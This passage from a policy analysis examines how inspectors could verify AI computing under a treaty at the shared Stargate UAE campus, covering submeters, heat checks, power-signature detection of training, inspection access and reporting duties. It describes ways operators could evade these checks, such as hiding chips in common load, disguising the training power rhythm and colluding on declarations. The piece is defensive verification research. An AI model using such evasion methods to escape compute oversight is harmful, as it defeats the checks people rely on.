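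The amount of computing a megawatt supports also changes over time. Epoch AI projects that Stargate's first 200 megawatts will provide the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, and that the full 1,000 megawatts will provide 2.02 million. That is five times the power but eight times the computing, presumably because later buildings will get newer chips. A metering error of one megawatt in 2028 would therefore conceal more computing than the same error today.

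### Checking the meters with heat

A dishonest landlord might connect undeclared computers to the switchboard that supplies the chillers. The operators' submeters would read correctly, and the common load would look slightly larger than usual. But the hidden computers would still produce heat, which inspectors can calculate from the coolant:

**heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise**

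The specific heat is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of the liquid by one degree, about 4.18 kilojoules for water. If the liquid took up 90 per cent of the heat, which is Lenovo's figure, the Emirati operator's 200 megawatts of computers would put about 180 megawatts into it. For water warming by 10 degrees, about 4,300 kilograms would have to flow through the halls every second.

An error of a tenth of a degree in measuring that temperature rise would change the heat estimate by 1 per cent, equivalent to 2 megawatts of IT load or about 1,000 chips. A flow meter adds its own error. Inspectors would also need a sample of the coolant, because antifreeze and other additives lower its specific heat. The heat check is therefore less precise than a good submeter, but it uses different instruments and would detect a power supply that bypasses the electricity meter.

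Suppose someone hides 20 megawatts of computers in the common load. Spread evenly over the 1,000-megawatt cluster, they would add 2 per cent to the heat, which might be hard to distinguish from measurement error. If they were all in one 100-megawatt building, it would give off 20 per cent more heat than its declared computers could produce. Inspectors should therefore measure the heat hall by hall, or at least building by building, before the pipes join.

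Cooling equipment also provides a rough check from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate a site's IT capacity by counting the cooling units in satellite images and the fans on each unit. When operators share chillers, the estimate covers all the operators together. It also reflects how much the equipment could cool, which may be well above the load on any given day.

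### Power unaccounted for

The assumed error of 0.5 per cent is fairly cautious. International standards for large electricity meters include accuracy classes of 0.5 and 0.2 per cent, although the transformers that connect a meter to a high-voltage line add some error. If the overall error were 0.2 per cent, the uncertainty in the worked case would fall to about 1,200 chips at the site meter and 200 at the Emirati submeter.

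Nuclear inspectors have long worked with accounts that never balance exactly. They call the difference between a plant's recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material "material unaccounted for". A small difference is normal, because material sticks in pipes and every measurement has some error. The IAEA's standard agreement requires the agency to state the difference and its limits of accuracy.

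At a very large plant, however, even a normal error can be alarming. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its accounts are accurate to 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one nuclear weapon. Inspectors can't rely on the balance alone, so they also use cameras, seals and visits.

A treaty on AI could define "power unaccounted for" in the same way, as the site's total minus all the submetered loads. In the worked case, the meters' errors would typically combine to about 7 megawatts, the power used by about 3,700 chips. Whether that is precise enough depends on the treaty's threshold. The American proposal of 2024 would have required a report from a cluster of about 34,000 GB300 chips, so the balance would be precise enough to expose a hidden cluster of that size. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, six such chips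 could be enough to require a declaration, and a power balance at this scale would be too imprecise to find them.

The comparison with nuclear material is limited because an inspector can weigh plutonium even when it is in storage. A chip that is switched off draws no power, so it won't appear in the balance until it is running.

### Existing rules for shared plant

The European Union already collects energy figures from data centres with several tenants, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024) require each entry in a European database to name both the owner and the operator of the data centre and give its location and type. Verizon's *Data Center Environmental Performance Public Disclosure* (2026) shows that the types include "colocation", where customers install their own machines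 in someone else's building, and "co-hosting", where they use machines that the centre provides.

The operators' annual reports include IT power demand and total energy consumption, according to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the data-centre industry's European association. These figures cover the whole centre, so the scheme can compare sites without determining how much of the chillers' electricity each tenant used.

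Getting figures from the tenants was more contentious. In January 2024 DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology trade association, asked the Commission to give tenants until 2026 to disclose data about their IT equipment. It also questioned whether customers could share aggregated data with the facility operator, and whether confidential data would be safe. The same difficulty would arise in Abu Dhabi, where Oracle would give information to a landlord whose parent company also sells cloud computing. Tenants could avoid this by sending their figures directly to the inspectorate.

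US pollution rules address a similar problem at power stations where several boilers share one chimney. Under Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the owner may measure the gas in each boiler's duct before the ducts join, or measure it in the chimney and report the boilers' emissions together. If the rules cover only some of the boilers, the owner may measure the others' emissions separately and subtract them from the chimney's total, or attribute the whole total to the regulated boilers.

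The owner may also divide the stack's total fuel energy among the units in proportion to each unit's output, as long as they burn similar fuel. Dividing a shared cooling load in proportion to IT load would need a similar condition. An older air-cooled hall probably needs more cooling power per megawatt of IT load than a liquid-cooled one, so a simple proportion would understate the air-cooled hall's share.

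If an operator refuses a submeter, the treaty could count all the unexplained power at the site as that operator's computing, just as Part 75 lets an owner attribute all of a stack's emissions to its regulated boilers. No known draft treaty does this, but this rule would give operators a strong reason to accept meters.

### What can power reveal about the work?

A submeter shows how much power a hall draws and when. Researchers have made quick progress in working out whether it can also show what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged it "likely difficult" to classify the chips' work from measures such as power consumption, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

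In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular power swings that training produces. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together, pause to exchange results, and start again about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls at the same pace. An ordinary inference workload has no steady rhythm because users' requests arrive at random.

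In their simulations, a meter taking at least two readings a second detected 96 per cent or more of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute windows. Of the eight ways they tested to hide the rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle often defeated the method. The strongest version of this disguise hid training in 73 per cent of the windows, but a full day of readings still revealed 87 per cent of the runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise required 93 per cent more computing to train an equally good model.

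These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, because the researchers had no measurements from a real one. Other machinery with a regular cycle could also set off the alarm. If a treaty let the American operators train models but limited the Emirati one to inference, a rhythm in the shared site's total power draw would not show whether the Emirati operator had broken that limit. Inspectors would need fast submeters on each operator's supply.

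The racks planned for Stargate UAE may make the method unusable. NVIDIA has put energy storage into the GB300's power supplies to smooth the power drawn from the grid. It also describes a "burner" that keeps power consumption up for a while after a job ends, so that it falls gradually. Both features are meant to protect the grid, not to hide anything, but they could flatten the signal that Kimpson and colleagues rely on. They acknowledge that if the storage sits inside the racks, the meter must move closer to the chips.

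Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a sensor at the chip by clamping a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recording 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A program that had learned only the permitted work (idling and inference) flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

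The weak point is that inspectors have to record permitted work on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm's threshold, the program stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and raised no false alarms that might have revealed the fault. The cost of the sensors is another obstacle. Even with one probe for each four-chip tray, Stargate's first 200 megawatts would need about 25,000 probes, and nobody has shown that the method works on four chips at once.

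According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), total energy is an even weaker guide to how much computing took place. The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on its voltage and on the length and values of the numbers it processes, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore run the declared work unusually efficiently and use the energy it saves for hidden work.

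Kimpson and colleagues measured how much computing could be hidden on Nvidia A100 chips, assuming a perfect meter. In the worst case, meter readings could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use numbers stored in fewer bits, which the chip processes faster. The 116 per cent is an upper bound, but a schedule designed to cheat still hid at least 41 per cent. With the most extra access they considered, which included rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, the upper bound fell to 5.9 per cent.

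If the last figure held for the 103,000 chips in the Emirati halls, it would equal the full output of about 6,000 chips. The submeter's own error was equivalent to only 500 chips. Better electricity meters would therefore do little to limit hidden work, because most of the uncertainty is in how much computing the chips do with the electricity. None of these methods can identify the customer or the model.

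### The cables between the halls

Suppose Oracle and Core42 each have a hall with its own meter and an accurate declaration. If a fast cable joins the halls, the two companies could still train one model together, and neither declaration would show the combined run.

Engineers measure how tightly a cluster is connected by its bisection bandwidth, which is the smallest total capacity of the links that must be cut to split the network into two equal halves. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) calls this the dominant factor in how well training scales across a cluster. For a treaty, the useful measure would be the total capacity of the links between one operator's halls and the other's, even if the halls differed in size.

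The capacity of that cut matters because training a model jointly across two halls takes far more bandwidth than serving users. Two halls training a model with a trillion parameters must combine their corrections to it, one number per parameter. At 16 bits per number, each hall sends 16 trillion bits each time, so doing this every second requires a link of 16,000 gigabits per second. Sending users a million tokens (fragments of words) every second, at four bytes each, requires about 0.03 gigabits per second.

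*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a physical limit based on this gap. Chips would be split into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group but only slow ones to everything else, which is enough for inference but not for training. At the campus, this limit would allow a slow link between Oracle's hall and Core42's but forbid a fast one.

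But a slow link does not rule out joint training. At 100 gigabits per second, the exchange in the example would take 160 seconds. That is far too slow for developers who need an exchange every second, but those who combined their corrections only every few hundred steps could tolerate it. On Harack and colleagues' pessimistic assumption, no practical limit on the cable would be low enough to prevent joint training.

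Inspectors could instead check what passes through it. Baker and colleagues describe tamper-evident network taps that record random samples of the data entering and leaving the AI chips. They consider it feasible to tap connections between servers, but very difficult to tap those between individual chips. Inspectors would check the samples against the operator's declared code. They would also have to make sure that no significant data was leaving by another route, which is difficult in a building with so many cables.

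The network is a harder problem than the shared plant. Electricity and heat have to balance, so a missing quantity shows up somewhere in the measurements. That check doesn't work for data, because an operator can copy, compress or encrypt them, and the amount that crosses a cable reveals little about its purpose.

Submeters might still help expose joint training. If two halls trained one model in step, both would have to wait for the slowest chip, so their power use should rise and fall together, and any drift in that rhythm should appear in both. Two unrelated runs would be unlikely to match for long. This is an inference from Kimpson and colleagues' account of training, and nobody is known to have tested it. The method would fail if the halls exchanged results only occasionally, or if the racks smoothed out the fluctuations in power.

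### What separate sites would change

If the UAE spreads the later phases around the country, fewer operators may have to share power and cooling equipment. Zanon notes that each extra site would need its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling. At a site with only one operator, the grid meter would measure the power used by that operator's computers and their cooling, so nobody would have to divide the load between operators.

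The PUE would also matter less at each site. For a 50-megawatt site, an uncertainty of 0.02 is 1 megawatt, or about 500 chips. But if 80 such sites were all wrong in the same direction, the errors would add up to 80 megawatts, or 41,000 chips. Submeters would still be worthwhile if the treaty limited a country's total computing.

Duplicate power and cooling equipment would create new gaps in the balance. According to The Straits Times, the redesign may include extra backup power. Generators inside the fence can run computers without drawing power through the grid meter, so inspectors would also have to meter the generators or check their fuel. Extra cooling would make satellite estimates less reliable. If a 50-megawatt site had enough chillers for 75 megawatts, researchers who counted them could overestimate its computing by half.

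Smaller sites are also harder to recognise in the electricity records. A utility can see a steady 10-megawatt load, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), but cannot tell from its size alone whether it is an AI centre or another kind of data centre. A cluster equivalent to 1,000 H100s draws about 1 megawatt, similar to a large hospital or a cold store. Foreign inspectors would depend on the Emirati utilities for the list of connected customers. If that list omitted a single 50-megawatt site, the site could hold several times as many chips as the meters in the worked case would miss.

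## How would inspectors reach each part, and whose consent would they need?

Inspectors would need the UAE's consent to reach any part of the campus, because only Emirati officials can admit foreigners to the country and order a company there to let them in. They would also need American help, because the US government would want a say over what they saw in Oracle's and OpenAI's halls, and the UAE can't easily compel those companies to hand over records they keep in the United States. The companies need not have a veto, but they control access to the halls and the computers inside.

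Governments faced a similar problem in 1987, when the United States had to let Soviet officers into American missile bases on other countries' soil.

### Soviet inspectors in Western Europe

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, committed the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of the American missiles were in West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, Moscow wanted the treaty to bind West Germany too, which had missiles of its own, but Washington insisted on only two parties. The host countries therefore had no duties under the treaty, although some inspections would take place on their territory.

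Under the INF Treaty, each superpower declared the missiles it possessed, wherever they were, according to the text published by NTI, an American nuclear-security group. The host countries declared nothing. The American list covered 34 sites in six countries, including a Dutch base that had no missiles. An AI treaty could list empty data halls in the same way. Although only one state declared each missile, the first data exchange still counted some support facilities twice because they shared a site. The two sides corrected this in July 1988.

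Three days after signing the treaty, the United States made a separate agreement with the five hosts, the text of which is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991). The United States remained "fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for its bases abroad. The hosts agreed to help it carry out the inspections but took on no other treaty duties, and they kept the right to enforce their own laws. Britain and Belgium also exchanged notes directly with the Soviet Union. A Belgian Chamber of Representatives document shows that the Belgian government asked parliament to approve both the agreement and the notes.

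The Soviet Union had to give at least 16 hours' notice before a team landed. Washington passed the notice to the host country at once, and the host had 90 minutes to approve the flight. It could change the route, but the agreement did not let it refuse the inspection. The team named the base only after landing, and the host might learn which one just an hour before the inspectors set off. The host had to help get them there within nine hours of the team naming the base.

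American officials escorted the inspectors throughout, and the host country could nominate one or more members of the escort. The inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, also required the escort to include staff from the base. Host countries issued two-year visas, waived customs duties and gave the inspectors diplomatic immunity. They could object to an individual inspector only because of a criminal offence or a past expulsion. They could also examine the inspectors' equipment alongside the Americans and ask for a briefing afterwards. The United States could not accept changes to the inspection rules that directly affected the host countries without their express agreement.

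Soviet teams began inspections in Europe on 4 July 1988, at two bases in West Germany. By the end of August they had made 31 inspections in the United States and Western Europe. Richter writes that the results on both sides generally confirmed the declarations.

### What a US–UAE agreement would have to contain

A similar agreement for Abu Dhabi would first have to settle who is responsible to the inspectorate if inspectors are refused entry. If a treaty required the United States to declare the American halls, then under the 1987 model Washington would be responsible for access that only the UAE could grant. The UAE would therefore have to promise access in advance, as the five hosts did.

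If the UAE declared the halls, as the rules for private chemical plants suggest it should, the agreement would mainly protect American interests. The UAE would promise that American officials could accompany inspectors into American halls. The United States would promise not to use its power over Oracle and OpenAI to obstruct an inspection. Without that promise, the two governments could give a company contradictory orders. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, so Oracle might need a licence to explain its equipment to an inspector whom Emirati law required it to help. The agreement would have to include a standing licence for such explanations.

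The choice of inspectors would be harder than in 1987. American law bars citizens of countries that Washington lists as sponsors of terrorism from entering the United States as nuclear inspectors under the Additional Protocol, according to the text published by Justia, a legal website. Iran is on that list. The UAE would probably want the same right to bar inspectors by nationality, but the grounds for objection in the 1987 agreement are too narrow to allow it. The UAE has recent reason for concern about Iran, because in October 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, warned that data centres across the region could become targets if the war resumed, as Zanon reports.

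The UAE might also ask for a quota on inspections. Under the INF Treaty, each side could at first make 20 short-notice inspections a year, with no more than half of them in any one host country. If the other 4 gigawatts became 80 scattered sites, ten visits a year would reach one site in eight each year.

Washington could probably conclude such an agreement without a separate vote in the Senate. President Reagan sent the 1987 agreement there only "for the information of the Senate", according to FAS's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*. The UAE would need a law requiring Khazna and its tenants to cooperate, and officials on duty at all hours to receive notices. The five hosts under the 1987 agreement had to set up new units in their armed forces and ministries.

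### One inspection, from notice to report

In the invented four-hall layout from earlier, Oracle runs halls 1 and 2, OpenAI runs hall 3, Core42 runs hall 4, and halls 3 and 4 share a cooling plant. In this example, the UAE declares the halls and chips, the United States declares large training runs, and an international inspectorate sends a team. The table is inferred from the older treaties, since no AI treaty assigns these roles.

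| Step | Whose permission | Who escorts |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None; the UAE acknowledges it | Nobody yet |
| Entry to the UAE | The UAE | Emirati officials |
| Entry to the site | The UAE; Khazna opens the gate | Emirati officials and Khazna's staff |
| Shared plant room | The UAE, on terms agreed with both operators | Emirati and American officials, Khazna's engineers |
| OpenAI's hall | The UAE for entry; the United States and OpenAI for protected data | Emirati and American officials, OpenAI's staff |
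| Core42's hall | The UAE; Core42 opens the doors | Emirati officials and Core42's staff |
| Records | The state where the records are | That state's officials and the company's staff |
| Report | None; both states may comment | Nobody |

**Notice.** The IAEA's Additional Protocol normally requires 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site inspectors are already visiting. A day's notice is short enough for counting chips, because moving them overnight would be difficult and conspicuous. Core42's 25,000 chips would fill about 350 racks, each weighing more than a tonne. But an operator could stop a training run or delete its logs within minutes. To detect training, inspectors would need instruments already in place, and operators would have to preserve their logs from the moment the notice arrived.

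Inspectors under the INF Treaty could stand at a site's exits and search any vehicle big enough to carry a missile or its equipment. This method would be weaker at a data centre because a server fits in a car. Inspectors could still stop whole racks from leaving, and check serial numbers against the declaration to see whether smaller parts were missing.

**The operators' halls.** Khazna told Khaleej Times in August that it expected to hand over capacity to customers this year. After the handover, its staff may no longer be able to open a tenant's hall. Emirati law could compel OpenAI to open the door, but an order for a password held in San Francisco would be much harder to enforce.

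### What managed access would protect

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it matters most in a challenge inspection, which one state can demand when it suspects another of cheating. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off data displays. It may also ask inspectors to choose a random sample of rooms instead of seeing all of them. If it withholds full access to an object or room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it withheld is unrelated to the suspected cheating.

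Military treaties have similar rules. The protocol for inspecting conventional forces in Europe, which Britain set out in *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), gives the inspected state "the right to shroud" sensitive objects and restricts photographs of them. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could look only inside spaces large enough for a relevant missile, stage, launcher or piece of support equipment. In a data centre, the equivalent test would be whether a room has enough power and cooling. A closed room without a heavy cable or a coolant pipe can't run a 140-kilowatt rack, so inspectors could probably rule it out from the doorway.

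Under the Additional Protocol, a state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or prevent the spread of information useful for making nuclear weapons. *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a summary from NNSA, the American nuclear security agency, explains that the IAEA must agree to arrange managed access when a state asks for it. But the limits on access must still let inspectors obtain credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The UAE has had an Additional Protocol in force since 2010, so its nuclear officials already know the procedure.

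Model weights would be fairly easy to protect if inspectors were only counting chips. OpenAI could turn its screens off and keep outside devices away from its machines while the team read serial numbers and power meters. If the treaty limited which models a company may train, the weights would become relevant, and inspectors could use the secure hardware that Baker and colleagues propose. The United States would have to consent to any tests, since it would have declared the training run and has a strong interest in keeping the weights secret.

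Access to customers' data needs different limits. Inspectors might have to know how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they would rarely need the customer's name. OpenAI could replace names with codes and let the inspectorate confidentially check a few codes against the real names. If a customer were Abu Dhabi's government or a foreign ministry, inspectors might need its consent before looking at the content of its work.

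OpenJurist's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reproduces an American law that could serve as a model. Under that law, inspections in the United States may not extend to pricing, sales, personnel, patent or research data unless the Additional Protocol requires it, but they may cover production and shipment data. For a data centre, production would roughly mean hours of chip use, and shipments would be deliveries of chips. Training code would most likely count as research data, so an AI treaty that relied on inspecting that code would have to require access expressly.

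### The national-security exclusion

The American national-security exclusion keeps inspectors out, rather than limiting what they see once inside, as managed access does. The United States need not apply its Additional Protocol where that would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to associated places and information, according to the official analysis *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. Congress wrote into law that in such cases the United States "will not allow any inspection activities, nor make any declaration", according to the text on Justia. The law also bars giving the IAEA classified information. A defence programme that wants the exclusion must justify it in writing.

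The same exclusion in an AI treaty could leave a large gap. If one of the mountain sites reportedly under consideration for military data held 50 megawatts of computing, the UAE could leave 25,000 chips off the register. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that parts of other large projects, including Dubai's new airport, may also go underground, so satellites might not reveal the site. The United States could use the exclusion too, for instance if OpenAI did work for the Pentagon in Abu Dhabi.

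The exclusion would be easiest to abuse in a hall with both civilian and military customers. Core42 could run one job for the Emirati armed forces and claim that all 25,000 chips in hall 4 were off limits to inspectors. A treaty could prevent this by applying the exclusion only to the racks used for military work and requiring the operator to keep them separate from the rest.

Congress noted that the United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, had accepted the Additional Protocol voluntarily. The UAE has no comparable status in nuclear law, but it would probably refuse a stricter rule than the United States accepted in an AI treaty. Both states could accept a narrower exclusion, under which a state would declare a military hall's location and maximum power only to the inspectorate. Inspectors would stay outside, read the main meter and assume that all the power was used for computing.

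After Iran's attacks, the UAE might refuse even to give the location. The treaty could then cap each country's secret capacity at, say, 100 megawatts. Inspectors would have to check the cap by comparing chip imports and electricity records with the sites they knew about, because they could not visit the secret ones.

### The shared plant room

The conflict between inspecting one company and protecting the other's confidential information is most direct in the plant room that serves both OpenAI and Core42. Suppose a meter there shows that the computers in the two halls together draw 88 megawatts, and an inspector measures OpenAI's share at 49. Core42's computers must then draw 39 megawatts, enough for about 20,000 chips. Flow and temperature gauges on the shared water pipes would allow a similar calculation. Repeated readings would reveal more, because if Core42's load rose whenever the Emirati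 air force held an exercise, an observer could guess that the air force was the customer.

Khazna may know each tenant's electricity consumption from billing. Its parent, G42, also owns OpenAI's neighbour, Core42, so Core42 could already know OpenAI's load without any inspection. Under the treaty, foreign inspectors would know the loads too, and American escorts might learn Core42's.

Sealed submeters would reduce the number of people who need to enter the room. Each operator's meter could sit in a tamper-evident box that opens only when the inspectorate and the operator both use their keys. INF inspectors stored their equipment under a dual-key system, and could install data authentication devices at missile factories they monitored permanently. A submeter could similarly sign its readings electronically, so that a landlord could not alter them undetected. Someone would still have to enter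 occasionally to check for a cable bypassing the meter, but the operators could turn off their displays first, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

Publishing only the total load would hide each operator's share from outsiders but not from the other operator. If OpenAI used 49 megawatts and the published total was 88, it could work out that the other operator used 39. With a third operator, it would learn only the combined load of the other two. A quarterly average would reveal less than a daily figure. The inspectorate would still need the separate readings, because errors in them can cancel out in the total.

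Joint escorts would make it harder for either government to steer inspectors away from a cable or secretly tamper with a meter. But they would not help confidentiality, because each escort is another person who can read a gauge. Emirati officials would have good reason to object if an American escort could see the power load of a hall that did military work. To prevent this, American and Emirati escorts could watch the inspection together with the displays off, and each operator's own escort could be present when its meter box was open.

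Combining all three is probably best. The inspectorate would receive separate readings from sealed submeters, other governments would receive only totals, and escorts from both states would attend visits to the room. This would require more trust in the inspectorate than the INF Treaty required in its inspectors. Soviet inspectors needed Moscow's permission to disclose what they learned, but they worked for Moscow, whereas international inspectors would have to keep the separate readings even from their own governments.

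### Records and the report

Some of OpenAI's records are likely to be in California, where the UAE's consent would not give inspectors access. Under the American law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company can refuse a routine inspection, and the government must then seek a warrant. An AI treaty would probably need a similar law. US government personnel must accompany IAEA inspectors at all times during Additional Protocol inspections in the United States. A visit to Abu Dhabi could therefore require a second inspection in California, with different escorts.

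At the end of an INF inspection, the team had two hours to give its escorts a written report. The report contained only facts, such as the number of missiles seen and the measurements taken. A member of each side signed every measurement, and the inspected side could add comments but not remove a finding. Richter notes that only the governments could judge whether anyone had broken the treaty. For Abu Dhabi, the report could have a common part for both states and a confidential annex for each operator. The UAE might object to an annex about OpenAI that it could not read, since the inspection would take place on its territory. In 1987, the host countries accepted an arrangement that entitled them only to a briefing.

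### Two partners with the same interest

Joint escorts and signatures are much less reassuring if both governments want the same result. The UAE is "all in on American tech", its ambassador said in the May speech that Khaleej Times covered. In return for American chips, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times. Washington and Abu Dhabi might argue over which of them should count a hall, but both could benefit if the campus looked smaller to others. If they agreed to describe 20 megawatts of computing as cooling, they could hide about 10,000 chips.

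The American and West German escorts of 1988 were also allies, and shared an interest in a clean report. The inspections were credible because the inspectors worked for a rival. Joint escorts in Abu Dhabi would help each partner check that the other was not cheating it, but would give China little assurance about what the two had agreed between themselves.

The two governments' interests sometimes diverge. American officials worry that Chinese customers will use Emirati computers, so they have a reason to want an honest count of the chips in Core42's hall. But if they found undeclared chips there, they might prefer to settle the matter privately, because exposure would embarrass both governments.

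The inspectorate should therefore own the meter for the shared cooling plant, choose which halls to visit and include inspectors from outside the partnership. Including outsiders makes the right to reject inspectors more important than it was in 1987. If the UAE could reject every Iranian inspector and the United States every Chinese one, the governments most likely to doubt the report would have nobody on the team. A treaty could let a state reject individuals but require it to accept some inspectors from countries that are not its allies. The UAE could then keep Iranians out, as long as it admitted inspectors from other countries that Iran or China trusted.

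## Which division of duties would work best?

The best arrangement would probably be for the UAE to report the buildings, the power and cooling equipment and the chips, while the operator's home state reports who runs the chips and for what. Leaving all the reporting to the UAE is a close second, and would be better for a treaty that limited only hardware. Having each home state declare all its companies' capacity would work less well, as would having a joint US–Emirati body report for both governments. No known source compares these four arrangements for the campus, so this ranking is an inference from older treaties and some invented figures.

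### A specimen gigawatt

All the figures in the specimen are illustrative. The phase has ten buildings with 100 megawatts of IT capacity each. Oracle runs 400 megawatts, OpenAI 200 and Core42 250, and the other 150 are unused. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the three operators have 425,000 chips. G42 owns the 100,000 that OpenAI runs.

Another 20,000 of G42's chips are still in crates. A declaration that listed only working halls would miss them. Storage on the site is plausible, since Khaleej Times reports that Khazna kept hundreds of pieces of equipment there in weatherproof storage before installing them. OpenAI also trains one model with 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, half in Abu Dhabi and half in Texas.

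The table shows who would report each line.

| Line (illustrative) | UAE declares everything | Home states declare | Split by layer | Joint body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten buildings, with up to 180 MW of common load | UAE | Nobody | UAE | Joint body |
| Oracle: 400 MW, 200,000 chips | UAE | United States | UAE for chips, United States for use | Joint body |
| OpenAI: 200 MW, 100,000 chips owned by G42 | UAE | United States, the UAE, both or neither | UAE for chips, United States for use | Joint body |
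| Core42: 250 MW, 125,000 chips | UAE | UAE | UAE for both | Joint body |
| Empty halls: 150 MW | UAE | Nobody | UAE | Joint body |
| Storage: 20,000 chips | UAE | UAE or nobody | UAE | Joint body |
| The training run | UAE, if OpenAI tells it | United States | United States | Joint body, if Washington supplies the Texas half |
| **Chips on the register (true figure 445,000)** | 445,000 | 325,000 to 545,000 | 445,000 | 445,000 |

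The totals assume that both governments are honest and competent.

### The UAE declares everything

If one government files one list, a chip could be listed twice only by clerical error, for instance if Khazna moved it between halls during the count. Omissions are the greater danger, because no other government would file anything that might expose them. The training run could also be left off the register, because the half done in Abu Dhabi would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

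Critics could say that this arrangement relies on a government that knows too little about how the computers are used and has a stake in the campus's landlord. The UAE could learn more by licensing operators only if they handed over their records of large training runs, including runs split between countries. But Emirati officials would have trouble checking a summary that OpenAI wrote in California. The government's stake matters less for hardware, because inspectors can count racks and read meters no matter who filed the declaration. The arrangement would therefore be better at verifying the chips than at verifying how they are used.

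### Each home state declares its companies' capacity

The range in the table comes from the chips that G42 owns and OpenAI runs. Suppose the United States counts the chips that American companies run, and the UAE counts the chips that Emirati companies own. The United States reports 300,000 and the UAE 245,000, so the register shows 545,000, with OpenAI's 100,000 counted twice. If the United States instead counts the chips that American companies own, and the UAE counts the chips that Emirati companies run, they report 200,000 and 125,000. OpenAI's chips and the ones in storage are then missing from the register.

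The treaty could make both governments count by owner, which would give the right total of 445,000 chips. But the UAE would then report the chips in OpenAI's halls, and a home-state rule is meant to make the operator's government answer for them. If both governments counted by operator, the register would omit the 20,000 chips in storage. Neither method would cover the empty halls.

The rule would also cover Emirati companies' facilities abroad. Core42 has raised its capacity at Lake Mariner in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts, and has facilities in Dallas, California and Minnesota, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's Core42 more than triples US data centre capacity to 60MW* (2026). The UAE would have to declare these to other governments, along with Core42's facilities in France and Italy. Washington might favour home-state reporting for the Abu Dhabi campus but still object to the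 UAE declaring a facility in New York.

The most serious weakness is that each government would vouch for buildings it has no right to enter. The INF Treaty is a partial precedent, because under it the United States declared its missiles in Western Europe and the host countries promised access. But the American government owned those missiles and its soldiers guarded them. It has no comparable presence in a hall that Oracle rents from Khazna.

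### The duties are split by layer

Here each occupied hall would have a reference number and a two-part entry. The table shows an illustrative entry for one of OpenAI's 50-megawatt halls over three months.

| Line | UAE's part | United States' part |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | SU-05-A | SU-05-A |
| Location | Coordinates, for the inspectorate only | Blank |
| Landlord and chip owner | Khazna; G42 | Blank |
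| Chips present | 25,000 | 25,000, as a check |
| Operator | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Average power | 46 MW, from the submeter | 46 MW, from OpenAI's records |
| Chip-hours used | Blank | 49 million |
| Large training runs | Blank | One, shared with a site in Texas |

Only the UAE's chip count would go into the register's total. The American count would be used only for comparison, so the two could never be added together to give 50,000. A chip could still appear twice if the UAE listed it both in storage and in a hall, but the repeated serial number would show the duplicate.

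The American part would also help expose a missing hall. If the UAE left out SU-05-A, the American entry would refer to a hall that wasn't on the register. For Core42's halls, however, the UAE is both the host and the home state, so it would file both parts, and a quarter of the specimen's capacity would have no report from a second country.

Reports of shipments could partly fill this gap. Nuclear inspectors compare what one plant reports sending with what the next plant measures on arrival, and call any discrepancy the shipper/receiver difference. The United States could likewise require Nvidia and AMD to report every chip bound for the UAE, wherever it was assembled. If those reports totalled 450,000 chips and the UAE declared 445,000, the UAE would have to explain the other 5,000. The check would not catch smuggled chips or chips from a Chinese supplier.

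The UAE might object that the American part of the form would describe the Emirati government's work. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times. To meet this objection, the form could list chip-hours in broad categories, such as training and serving users, without naming customers.

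A harder objection is that the two governments are partners and could agree on their figures beforehand, so matching reports might only look independent. No division of reporting duties can prevent that. But a false hall entry would have to match OpenAI's records, the submeter readings, the shipment reports and whatever inspectors found. Under the first arrangement, the UAE could write a false entry without involving Washington.

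### A joint body reports for both

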